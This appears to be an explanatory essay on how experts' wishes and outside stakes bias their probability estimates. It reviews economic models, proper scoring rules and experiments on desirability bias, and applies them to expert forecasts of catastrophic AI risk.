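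Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, give a formal version that deals with optimism. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. One of their examples is an investor who chooses how much to put into a risky asset and consumes the proceeds later. Leaving out a discount factor, her average well-being over the two periods is

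W = ½ Σ qₛu(cₛ) + ½ Σ pₛu(cₛ)

Here pₛ is the true probability of outcome s, qₛ is the probability she assigns to it, and u(cₛ) is the satisfaction she gets from what she can consume if s happens. The first sum is her pleasure in looking forward, and the second is the satisfaction she can actually expect. Her beliefs affect both sums because they determine how much she invests.

An investor with accurate beliefs chooses the best investment, and a slightly different one would be almost as good. A little optimism therefore worsens her choice very little, while her pleasure in looking forward rises in proportion to the optimism. The beliefs that maximise her well-being are usually somewhat optimistic. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that selects these beliefs as subconscious, so the investor believes her own probabilities.

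A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the bias depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose the evidence supports 65%, and the shareholder gains one unit of comfort for each percentage point by which she lowers her belief. If her belief is d points too low, decisions based on it cause a total loss of 0.1d² units, and she bears a share k of this loss. Her net gain is

d − 0.1kd²

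and it is largest when d = 5/k. If she bears the whole loss, she lowers her belief by 5 points, to 60%. If she bears a tenth of it, she lowers it by 50 points, to 15%. As her share approaches zero, her belief falls all the way to 0%.

That last result is implausible, and it comes from leaving out the need for justification. Brunnermeier and Parker acknowledge that their basic model limits beliefs only through the cost of acting on them, and they suggest that one could add a penalty for larger distortions. Kunda's plausibility constraint could supply that penalty. Suppose that justifying a belief that is d points too low costs the shareholder 0.025d² units of effort or discomfort, and half as much if the evidence is more ambiguous. Her most comfortable beliefs are then as follows:

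| Share of the loss she bears | Clearer evidence | More ambiguous evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 61% | 60.6% |
| None of it | 45% | 25% |

Ambiguity matters a great deal when other people bear the consequences of a person's mistakes, but hardly at all when she bears them herself. An expert who advises a regulator on catastrophic risk is closer to the bottom row, because the public would suffer most of the damage from a bad decision.

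A similar trade-off appears in Brunnermeier and Parker's example of a person who can exchange an uncertain income for a guaranteed one of the same average value. The person does best to stay optimistic and refuse when the uncertainty is small, but to be more realistic and accept when it is large. Brunnermeier and Parker also think their model fits many psychological experiments in which people were most optimistic when their answers did not affect what they received, but this is their interpretation of earlier research, and they did not test it.

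In his lecture *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, Bénabou (2014) contrasts motivated beliefs, which change with what a person stands to gain or lose, with fixed biases such as neglecting base rates. He counts confirmation bias among the fixed ones, whereas Montibeller and von Winterfeldt call it motivational. The cab experiment complicates his distinction, because participants stopped neglecting the base rate when they had a client to defend.

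### A prediction about distant risks

If these theories are right, experts' wishes should distort their probabilities most when an event is far in the future, the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody will be able to check the answer. Many of the probabilities in models of catastrophic AI risk meet all three conditions. But this is only a prediction. Most of the experiments behind it concerned matters such as caffeine, trivia games and potential romantic partners, and the economic argument depends on assumptions about what people enjoy and how much their mistakes harm them.

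Experts also differ from the people in the models. They may care a lot about accuracy, and poor arguments can damage their reputation among colleagues long before 2070. It's unclear how much this would reduce bias. Kunda suspected that an accuracy goal could increase bias in someone who also has a directional goal, because thinking harder produces better justifications. Nobody had seriously tested the idea when she wrote. Hutmacher and colleagues cite later studies in which strengthening accuracy goals somewhat reduced motivated reasoning.

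A direct test would be to ask experts with opposite stakes about events next month and events decades away. The theories predict that the two groups' estimates will differ more for the distant events. However, experts can also honestly disagree more about distant and ambiguous questions, and those with different stakes often already held different beliefs. A wider gap would therefore support the prediction only if the researchers could rule out prior beliefs as the cause.

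## Why payment for accuracy does not cancel an outside stake

An analyst who suspects a shareholder of shading her estimate could pay the shareholder for accuracy. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend scoring rules against wishful thinking. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which an expert who cares only about the payment does best by reporting the probability she believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), forecasting websites use such rules to evaluate their users, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score. But the proof that an expert does best by reporting honestly assumes that she gains nothing else from her answer, which may be far from true of a shareholder.

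### An expert who cares only about the score

Under the Brier score, also known as the quadratic rule, the expert's loss depends on the square of her error. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who reports the probability r loses

k(r − o)²

where k sets the size of the payments. (The analyst would normally give her a fixed fee first and take the loss out of it.) If k is $1,000 and she reports 10%, she loses $810 if the event happens and $10 if it doesn't.

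If she believes the probability is q, her expected loss is

qk(1 − r)² + (1 − q)kr² = k(r − q)² + kq(1 − q)

Her report doesn't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best to report q. If her belief is 10%, she expects to lose $90 by reporting it and more by reporting any other number.

### Adding a stake

Now suppose that she also gains b for each unit by which her report falls, perhaps because alarming estimates lower the price of her shares. Each unit she adds to r costs her b, so she wants to minimise

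k(r − q)² + kq(1 − q) + br

The slope of this expression is 2k(r − q) + b. Setting it to zero gives her best report:

r = q − b/(2k)

Her best report is her belief minus b/(2k), or zero if that is negative. Suppose she believes the risk is 10%, k is $1,000, and she gains $1 for each percentage point she takes off her report. A full unit of probability is 100 points, so b is $100, and her best report is 0.10 − 100/2,000, or 5%, which is half of what she believes. Underreporting costs her $2.50 in expected score and gains her $5 from the stake.

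The shift is five percentage points whatever she believes. It turns 65% into 60% and 2% into zero.

Real stakes can be much larger. An employee with $1 million of shares who expects the price to fall by 1% for each percentage point in her estimate has a stake of $10,000 per point, so b is $1 million. To limit her distortion to one point, the analyst would need a k of $50 million. If she honestly reported 10%, she would expect to lose $4.5 million, and would lose $40.5 million if the event happened. Few risk assessments have the budget for payments on this scale.

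Asking a panel instead of one employee doesn't lower the total cost. If twenty such employees take part and the share price responds only to their average, each has a twentieth of the influence and needs a k of only $2.5 million, so the total is still $50 million.

Some forecasting competitions create an extra stake by rewarding only the top scorer. A forecaster who believes an event is 90% likely may then prefer to report 99%, because a more extreme forecast can improve her chance of coming first even though it worsens her expected score. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that such misreporting can persist in larger competitions, but that under some conditions forecasters report close to what they believe.

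### The flat maximum

A small stake can move the report so far because the expected score barely changes near the honest answer. With a k of $1,000, reporting one point too low costs ten cents, and reporting ten points too low costs $10. Lowering the report by a fifth point adds 90 cents to the cost, and a sixth adds $1.10, so an expert who gains $1 per point stops at five. Slight optimism similarly did little harm to Brunnermeier and Parker's investor.

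Von Winterfeldt had written about this problem four decades before he and Montibeller recommended scoring rules. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973), he and Ward Edwards examined experiments in which psychologists pay people for correct responses. They argued that whenever someone chooses from a continuum of answers, fairly large changes in the answer barely change her expected earnings, so the maximum of a proper scoring rule is inevitably quite flat. They called payments "almost always rather feeble" as instructions. For payments to work, they said, a participant who ignores them must end up considerably worse off than one who tries to maximize them. Under the $1,000 rule, an expert who believes 10% but carelessly writes 20% expects to lose $100 instead of $90.

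Raising k makes the penalty steeper, but it also makes the payments riskier. With k at $50 million, an expert who reports 10% loses either $40.5 million or $0.5 million. If she dislikes risk, she can narrow the gap by moving her report toward 50%, where she loses the same amount either way. *Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2013) used theory and experiments to study what happens when the payments grow, when forecasters have a financial stake in the event, and when they can hedge. It found "complex distortions" in the reported beliefs.

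In theory, paying experts in chances of winning a fixed prize should remove the effect of risk aversion. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a rule of this type in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and found that participants who had information about the incentives reported less truthfully.

### The logarithmic rule

Under the logarithmic rule, the expert loses −k ln(r) if the event happens and −k ln(1 − r) if it doesn't. With the same kind of stake, her best report satisfies

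(q − r) / (r(1 − r)) = b/k

Without a stake, the right-hand side, b/k, is zero, so she reports q. With a stake, she lowers r until the left-hand side equals b/k. When r is small, the denominator is also small, so a slight reduction is enough.

The table gives the best reports under both rules for a stake of $1 per point. It uses a k of $1,000 for the quadratic rule and $500 for the logarithmic rule, which makes the two equally steep at 50%.

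| Expert's belief | Best report, quadratic rule | Best report, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 45% |
| 10% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 2% | 0% | 1.7% |

For small probabilities, the best report under the logarithmic rule is about q/(1 + b/k), which here is five-sixths of the expert's belief. She understates a small risk by a fixed proportion but does not report zero, because that would expose her to an unlimited loss if the event happened. Under the quadratic rule, she can report a small risk as zero.

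That makes the logarithmic rule a better choice for rare disasters, but it doesn't cancel a large stake. At $10,000 per point and a k of $500, an expert who believes the risk is 10% would report about 0.005%. Limiting the distortion to one point takes a k of about $8.2 million, which is far less than $50 million but still implausible. The analyst also can't collect an unlimited loss, so she would have to cap it, which would weaken the penalty for reports near zero, where the rule is supposed to be strongest.

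### Payments that depend on a catastrophe

Paying for accuracy requires that somebody eventually finds out whether the event happened. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards consider payment the best way to validate people's responses, but only if the experimenter can tell which response is correct. Otherwise they see no alternative to "gentlemen's agreements".

Carlsmith's fourth question would resolve in 2070 at the latest. To an expert who discounts the future at 5% a year, $1,000 in 2070 is worth about $117 in 2026. The question also resolves only if the three earlier steps happen, which has a 20.8% probability by Carlsmith's numbers. The discount and the chance of no resolution together reduce the effective k from $1,000 to about $24. An immediate gain of $1 for each point she lowers her answer is then enough to make zero her best report, even if she is certain that the event will happen.

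One proposed way to reward expertise when nobody can check the answers is to score an expert's predictions of other people's information. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) uses the result that, under a proper scoring rule, people with more information get better scores for such predictions. But this result assumes that everyone started from the same beliefs, which is a strong assumption for experts on AI risk. And if the other experts have the same stake, an expert could score well by predicting their bias.

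A severe enough catastrophe would also prevent the analyst from settling the payment. If the event would kill the expert, or make money useless, the only loss that matters to her is the kr² she pays if it doesn't happen, which she minimises by reporting zero. This is her best answer even if she owns no shares in an AI company, and increasing k does not change that.

A forecast can also change the risk it predicts. Suppose a regulator will require a safeguard if the reported risk is 8% or more, and the safeguard would reduce the risk from 10% to 2%. An expert who honestly reports 10% triggers the safeguard and expects to lose $26 under the $1,000 quadratic rule. If she reports 8%, she still triggers the safeguard but expects to lose only $23.20. An expert who cares only about her score would therefore report 8%. The regulator could instead ask for the risk without the safeguard, but a report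 of 8% or more would still trigger the safeguard, so nobody would observe the outcome she was predicting.

### Stakes in the event and stakes in the report

An expert can also have a stake in the event itself, even if her report influences nothing. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, show that analysts can ignore complications from risk aversion only if the payments for accuracy are small and the expert's fortune, apart from those payments, is independent of the event. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had thought that small payments were enough.

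Suppose a disaster would wipe out most of the shareholder's savings, so that an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to her afterwards. Under small quadratic payments, her best report is 2q/(1 + q), where q is the probability she assigns to the disaster. If she believes the probability is 10%, she reports about 18%, because a higher report leaves her with more money if the disaster happens. In effect, she is buying insurance from the analyst. This incentive to report a higher number works against her interest in a low published estimate.

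*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane and Winkler, 1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. If each extra dollar is worth the same to the expert, she does best to report her true belief under all three, even if she has a stake in the event. If the value of an extra dollar varies but she has no stake, the lottery still works, and the other two work as the payments approach zero. If the value varies and she has a stake, all three can fail.

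This suggests choosing experts with no stake in the event and keeping the payments small. But only large payments can outweigh an expert's stake in the report.

### Offsetting a known stake

Instead of trying to outweigh an expert's outside stake, a decision maker can deduct it from the payment for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the ceremony moves indoors, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The mayor can pay him by a proper scoring rule and deduct whatever he gains from her decision, so that he has nothing to gain from steering it. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal in this setting pays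 a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision.

The same approach works for the shareholder who gains $1 for each point she lowers her report. If the analyst pays her $1 for each point she reports, the two amounts cancel, leaving only the quadratic rule. Her best report is again 10%, and k can stay at $1,000.

Such a scheme is much cheaper than setting k at $50 million, but it can still be expensive. An expert who would lose money from the deductions may refuse to take part and hope for a favourable decision. To ensure that she takes part, whatever she expects to happen without her, the decision maker may have to offer as much as the difference between her best and worst results. Boutilier advises choosing experts whose interests align with the decision maker's or are small by comparison, or who have to answer anyway, such as employees.

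The greater difficulty is measuring the stake. Suppose the shareholder gains $10,000 per point and the analyst estimates $9,000. The remaining $1,000 per point would still push her report to zero under the $1,000 rule, and the analyst would need a k of $5 million to limit the distortion to one point. To offset the stake exactly, the designer would have to know what each possible decision is worth to the expert under each possible outcome. Share prices are only part of that value. Nobody knows how many dollars per percentage point a wish to be proved right is worth. Asking the expert doesn't solve the problem, because an expert who is compensated for her losses has a reason to exaggerate them.

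Boutilier shows that if decision makers know each of these values only to within some margin, the expert can gain at most twice that margin by misreporting. Decision makers also need steep penalties only near the thresholds where a different report would change their decision. At a threshold the decision maker is indifferent between the two options, so a small misreport there does little harm. These results are useful to a regulator with one decision to make, but a published estimate of catastrophic risk is harder to protect because many people may use it for different decisions with different thresholds.

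### A belief that has already changed

Even if the analyst exactly offsets the stake, the shareholder will only report what she honestly believes, which may still be biased. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but her wishes have led her to believe 5%. Under the quadratic rule, 5% is then her best report, and she would expect to lose $2.50 by reporting 10%. The payment gives her a reason to keep the biased number, because she calculates her expected score from her own belief. If the analyst has not offset her stake of $1 per point, she lowers the 5% by another five points and reports zero.

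Payment could still help earlier, while the expert is forming her belief. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who has to predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can flip it as often as she likes today, at a fixed cost per flip. Under any proper scoring rule, she does best to report her actual estimate, but some rules give her more reason than others to keep flipping and improve it.

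The flat maximum limits this incentive as well. Suppose a day of reading would move the shareholder's belief from 10% to either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. Under the $1,000 quadratic rule, the reading improves her expected score by $2.50. Larger payments would lead her to read more, but the model treats reading as a coin flip, which gives the same evidence to anyone. In practice, the shareholder chooses what to read and when to stop, and if Kunda's suspicion is right, the extra effort could give her better arguments for the number she wanted.

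## Experiments that change what people want to be true

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Some of this may have been wishful thinking, but the figures do not show that wanting a victory caused anyone to expect one. Roosevelt's supporters may have known things about him that made them both like him and correctly expect him to win. Other voters may have first decided that he would win and then come to favour him, which is called a bandwagon effect. Krizan and Windschitl describe the same link between preferences and expectations among football fans, gamblers and professional investment managers, and the same alternative explanations are possible in each case.

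Desirability bias is the causal effect of wanting an outcome on how probable one judges it. To isolate this effect, researchers have to change what people want while keeping the evidence the same. They decide at random who will gain from an outcome, so that those who want it and those who don't are alike on average in everything else. If the two groups then give different estimates, the assigned stake caused the difference. Participants must also be unable to influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so her extra optimism may be justified.

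### Marked cards

The most common design comes from an experiment Marks published in 1951. The experimenter tells participants what share of the cards in a pack are marked. In one condition, a participant wins a point or some money if she draws a marked card, and in the other she loses that amount. Before each draw, she says whether she expects a marked card.

Marks tested children. When 10% of the cards were marked, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Averaged over all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose points.

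The psychologist Julian Rotter objected that such participants had no reason to keep their expectations separate from their wishes, because being wrong had no consequences for them. They might predict the card they hoped for without believing it would come, which would distort their reports but not their beliefs. Some later experimenters therefore told participants to be accurate, or paid them for accuracy.

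Krizan and Windschitl found 17 reports of experiments that varied desirability, most of which used cards or other games of chance. In their meta-analysis, the average effect differed greatly depending on what the experimenters asked participants.

| Task | Response | Samples (participants) | Average effect of desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outright prediction | 12 (841) | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
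| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 9 (286) | 0.01 standard deviations |
| Contests and other realistic events | Probability | 5 (409) | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 is a moderate effect. If 40% of people would predict a marked card when it costs them money, about 60% would predict one when it wins them money. The effect on probabilities in games of chance was practically zero, and half of the individual results were in the pessimistic direction. The effect for realistic events was small, and the estimate may be slightly too high because two experiments that found no significant effect did not report enough data to be included.

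Encouraging accuracy made little difference to the predictions. The odds ratio was 2.09 in experiments in which people were told or paid to be accurate and 2.31 in the others, although there were too few experiments to rule out a real difference.

The result for probabilities in games of chance offers limited reassurance, because a participant who knows that half the cards are marked can simply answer 50%, which leaves little room for her wishes to affect the answer. If she is asked to predict whether a card will be marked, an even split gives her no reason to favour either answer, so she may as well name the one she wants. The effect on predictions was largest for evenly split packs, with an odds ratio of 4.26, compared with 2.55 when 10% of the cards were marked, although the differences between packs were not statistically significant. Some of the bias in predictions could therefore come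 from people breaking ties in favour of their hopes, without any change in what they think the chances are.

Results varied widely when participants had to work out the probabilities of realistic events themselves. Price arbitrarily divided people into two teams for a dart-throwing contest and asked for the probability that each contestant would beat an opponent. The probabilities given by opposing teams differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, with each team favouring its own side. Klein promised participants $15 if a particular person won a contest at estimating numbers of dots. The prize affected their probabilities only if they had first seen the result of one round, which suggests they needed some evidence to interpret in their favour. Bar-Hillel and Budescu offered people a lottery ticket if the Dow Jones share index moved by at least 20 points, or if it did not. The ticket had no effect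 on their probabilities, but the experimenters had also promised $20 to the most accurate participant, and participants' comments suggested this may have suppressed the bias.

In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, participants earned more if a teammate beat an opponent at trivia. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic in hard ones, such as baroque music, but overall they showed no desirability bias. They may have thought mainly about how well the teammate would do and forgotten that the opponent would also find the easy questions easy.

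### Predictions and likelihoods

Park, Windschitl and colleagues later compared the two kinds of question without telling participants the odds. In one experiment in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, 269 undergraduates watched the end of a close college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student to the red or the white team, and they would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when white had the ball but trailed by one point.

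Some participants then predicted which team would win, and the others said which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically the same, and each had only two possible answers. Yet 75.4% of those making predictions chose their own team, compared with 48.9% of those judging likelihoods. Being assigned to red instead of white raised the share who predicted a red win by 50 percentage points, but the share who said red was more likely to win by less than two.

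A second experiment showed participants pictures from an obstacle race between a leader and a close runner-up. Each participant was assigned one of the athletes and would do a pleasant task if that athlete won, or write about an experience of losing if the athlete lost. The assignment changed predictions by 65 points. It changed judgments of who was more likely to win by 29 points, or by 24 points when participants answered on a six-point scale. Asking for likelihoods thus reduced the bias by more than half, but a substantial part remained.

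The difference came from people who had been given the runner-up. Of these, 82.3% predicted he would win, but only 44.2% said he was the more likely winner. Park and colleagues think people treat a prediction as an invitation to follow a hunch. They asked 101 people about a coworker's question on a football match. Respondents thought the coworker was asking somewhat more for their hunch when the question was who they predicted would win than when it was which team was more likely to win.

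Experts' predictions can also differ from the probabilities they give. Park and colleagues cite a study of oil and gas specialists, many of whom predicted that an exploration well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance. The study did not manipulate what the specialists wanted, so it cannot show that hope caused the mismatch. But it gives analysts a reason to ask experts "How likely is this?" instead of "Will this happen?", and to be wary of inferring an expert's probability from her predictions.

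### Threats and unclear evidence

Laboratory experiments on wishful thinking have mostly offered people something to gain. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, instead threatened them with something unpleasant. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one particular direction, the participant had a one-in-three chance of receiving an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer didn't affect that chance, so they had no practical reason to misreport what they saw.

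Participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. The experimenters varied which direction was dangerous, so a general tendency to see patches as tilting left cannot explain the gap. They then ran three larger online experiments in which the threat was losing money.

| Participants | Threat | Task | Reward for accuracy | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
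| 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one patch | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | Tilt of one patch | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| 426 | Losing £1 | Overall tilt of eight patches | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| 407 | Losing £1 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |

On average, participants were 8.3 points less accurate on dangerous patterns than on safe ones. This gap overstates how much they underestimated the danger, because it adds their errors on dangerous patterns to their extra success on safe ones. If half the patterns were dangerous, the gap means that participants reported danger about 46% of the time. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were. The average probability they gave that a pattern was dangerous was 48.6%, when the true share was 50%. This bias is small, but it appeared even under a payment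 scheme designed to reward honest answers.

Engelmann and colleagues base their predictions on a model similar to Brunnermeier and Parker's, in which a false belief brings relief from anxiety but costs money and mental effort. The predicted amount of wishful thinking is

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much anxiety about the future matters to her, q is the probability of a shock after a dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to deceive herself. Clear evidence makes λ large. Wishful thinking should therefore increase when the evidence is unclear or the threat is worse, and decrease when accuracy pays more.

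The prediction about evidence was correct in all four experiments. In the shock experiment, the gap was 2.4 points for the easiest patches and about 8 points for the hardest. The predictions about money had less support. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which could have been due to chance. In the same experiment, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8.

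Participants tried harder for the larger prizes, taking longer and saying they concentrated more. In the first three experiments this did not make them more accurate, probably because they could not keep studying a patch that had already disappeared. In the dot experiment, they had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots, and higher pay reduced wishful thinking among those who put in more effort and became more accurate. Payment seems to have helped by leading people to get better evidence, and it had no visible effect when they could not.

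Engelmann and colleagues mention an experiment by Simmons and Massey in which paying football fans up to $50 for accuracy also did not correct their excessive optimism about their team. But Zimmermann found that incentives can reduce motivated errors in memory, perhaps because people can recall more by trying harder.

The participants also differed consistently in how much wishful thinking they showed. The amount a person showed in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with the amount in the other half. Most people showed some wishful thinking, but others leaned toward pessimism. An analyst who corrected every expert's estimate by the average bias would therefore make some estimates worse.

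In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses, but they were pessimistic about gains. The researchers suggest that anxiety drives the effect, which would help explain why earlier experiments with prizes produced mixed results.

### Farmers and bakers

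Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, gave people a financial stake in a price they had to forecast. He showed 145 Oxford students twelve charts of supposed wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and asked them to predict each price at a later date. In half of the sessions the students were "farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half they were "bakers", who earned more if it was low. In most sessions, each £1,000 on the wheat price was worth £1 to the student. Everyone could also earn a bonus for accuracy under a logarithmic scoring rule.

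The farmers' predictions were on average £452 higher than the bakers', on a scale that ran from £4,000 to £16,000. Caution about money should have produced the opposite result, because a farmer who wanted to be sure of earning something could predict a low price and collect the bonus if her wheat sold badly. Mayraz excluded thirteen students who admitted afterwards that they had not always given their best guess. With them included, the difference was £390.

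He also varied the maximum bonus to find out whether people are less biased when mistakes cost more. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the expected difference between farmers and bakers in this experiment is proportional to

κσ² / α

where κ is the student's stake in the price, σ² measures how uncertain she is about it, and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. Multiplying the bonus by five should reduce the difference to a fifth. The measured difference was £298 with a bonus of £1, £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase may be due to chance, but the data were inconsistent with a decrease of the predicted size. They did agree with the model about uncertainty, since the difference was £635 for the more uncertain charts and £269 for the others.

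Mayraz found a larger bias among students who were more confident in their predictions. Farmers' and bakers' predictions differed by £628 among the more confident students and by £276 among the less confident, though the statistical evidence for this contrast was weak. If students had thought the task was hopeless and picked numbers they liked without believing them, the less confident students should have shown the larger bias.

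Mayraz's main result has not held up well. Huseynov (2021), in *Price Prediction Behavior*, registered a plan to repeat the experiment with a third group that had no stake in the price, to show whether farmers, bakers or both depart from a neutral forecast. Engelmann and colleagues report that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found apparent pessimism instead of wishful thinking in their replication. This fits Engelmann and colleagues' fifth experiment, because farmers and bakers both stood to gain money and neither could lose any. Mayraz's finding that payment does not reduce the bias has better support, since three of the experiments with shocks and losses found the same.

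### Working for one side

Experts often have a stake in an estimate because of whom they work for. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, describe experiments in which students took the two sides of a lawsuit, based on a real case, where an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Before negotiating, each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded and could earn a small bonus for being close. The students playing the motorcyclist predicted higher awards than those playing the driver, although both had read the same documents.

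The experimenters then varied when the students in 94 pairs learned their roles. When they learned them before reading the case, their predictions differed by about $18,500 and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned them only after reading it, their predictions differed by about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. The stakes and documents were the same, which means that much of the bias must have arisen while the students were reading. Timing also mattered in Tetlock's experiments, where telling participants that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they were told before seeing the evidence.

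Wanting to win is one explanation, but Mayraz points out another. A student who has to argue for the motorcyclist will look for arguments on the motorcyclist's side. If she later predicts the award from the arguments she remembers best, her prediction will be too high even if she doesn't care who wins. Mayraz avoided this problem by giving his farmers and bakers nothing to argue about. The random assignment of roles in the lawsuit shows that the role caused the bias, but not whether it did so through desire or attention.

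*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe the biased figures they give to a client. Participants estimated the value of a company as the auditor of either its seller or a possible buyer, and their estimates favoured their client. When the experimenters asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy, participants still favoured the same side. This suggests that they had come to believe their own reports, but it is not conclusive, because a modest payment gives people little reason to abandon a figure close to what they believe, as the flat maximum of scoring rules implies.

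*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment most relevant to risk assessment. The researchers paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a fee, with no bonus for accuracy, to assess how dangerous several offenders were. All of the experts reviewed the same files, but the researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

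Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. On a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires a good deal of judgment, the difference between the two sides was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. The difference was smaller on a second instrument, which experts score mostly from facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. As in the experiments with striped patches, bias was greater when the evidence left more to interpretation.

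The experts were trained and used standard instruments, and the researchers assigned them to a side. Real lawyers can also choose an expert who already agrees with them, so the experiment leaves out one cause of disagreement in court. It also does not show why the assignment affected the experts' scores. They may have wanted to please the lawyer, hoped for more work, felt that they belonged to a team, or simply read each file with one side's questions in mind. Whatever the reason, an analyst who needs an accurate estimate should note that professional training and a scoring manual did not make the scores independent of who was paying.

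### When a terrible outcome seems more likely

Some experiments find that people judge worse outcomes to be more probable, so people do not always underestimate what they fear. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, gave participants a clear visual display of how likely an event was, and varied how bad its consequences would be. When people could do something about the event, they judged it more probable if its consequences were extremely bad than if they were fairly neutral.

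Harris, Corner and Hahn propose that people are pessimistic because underestimating a risk can do more harm than overestimating it. Someone who overestimates the chance that a berry is poisonous misses a snack, while someone who underestimates it may die. Park and colleagues cite several other studies of such pessimism, which often start from the same idea.

The size of the resulting shift depends on how uncertain the person is. Suppose an expert thinks that the true frequency of an accident is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 20%. If errors in both directions are equally costly and the cost is proportional to the error, she does best to report the middle of the range, 10%. If each point of underestimation costs a times as much as a point of overestimation, she should report the value that she thinks the truth has a probability of a/(a + 1) of falling below:

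| Cost of underestimating, relative to overestimating | Best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 9 | 18% |

The expert has the same knowledge in all three rows, so if she reports 18%, she may be reasoning well about what to do but giving a misleading answer about how often accidents happen. She may not notice, because in everyday life people seldom have to separate the chance of a danger from how seriously to take it.

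The participants who faced shocks and losses underestimated the danger, which seems to contradict this. One difference is that they could do nothing to avoid it, so a higher estimate would have made them more anxious without protecting them. People may lean toward pessimism when an estimate could lead to a precaution, and toward optimism when it only affects how they feel while they wait. This would reconcile the results, but it remains a conjecture because the two sets of experiments used such different tasks. If it is correct, an expert who believes that a regulator will act on her estimate could overestimate the risk, while one who believes that nothing can be done could underestimate it.

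### From candy bars to rare events

Almost none of these experiments asked about rare events. The marked-card experiments went down to 10%, and most of the others used outcomes with probabilities near 50%. A difference of five percentage points is modest near 50%, but an estimate of 1% can't fall by five points. These results therefore don't show whether an expert who wants a rare disaster to be unlikely would lower an estimate of 1% to 0.9% or to 0.1%.

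The experiments are more informative about chains of conditional probabilities like Carlsmith's, because his individual steps range from 40% to 95%. Suppose that two experts with opposite stakes differ on each of the six steps by as much as Price's two dart teams differed. One gives Carlsmith's numbers, and the other's are uniformly lower:

| Difference on each step | First expert's final risk | Second expert's final risk |
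|---|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 percentage points | 5.1% | 1.6% |

A difference of ten points on each step cuts the final risk by more than two-thirds. This calculation assumes that the same bias appears at every step. It also uses the size of the bias measured in people who had just joined an arbitrary team to throw darts, and that bias was well above the average for realistic events.

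Experts know much more than these participants did, and knowledge should reduce the bias to the extent that it reduces ambiguity. It helps less when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Mayraz makes this point about finance, politics and war, where well-informed people commonly reach different conclusions and there is still plenty of uncertainty, so wishes can affect their judgments. Experts on unprecedented events have a similar problem because, however much they read, they cannot observe the event itself, just as the participants could not look again at a patch they had seen for 150 milliseconds.

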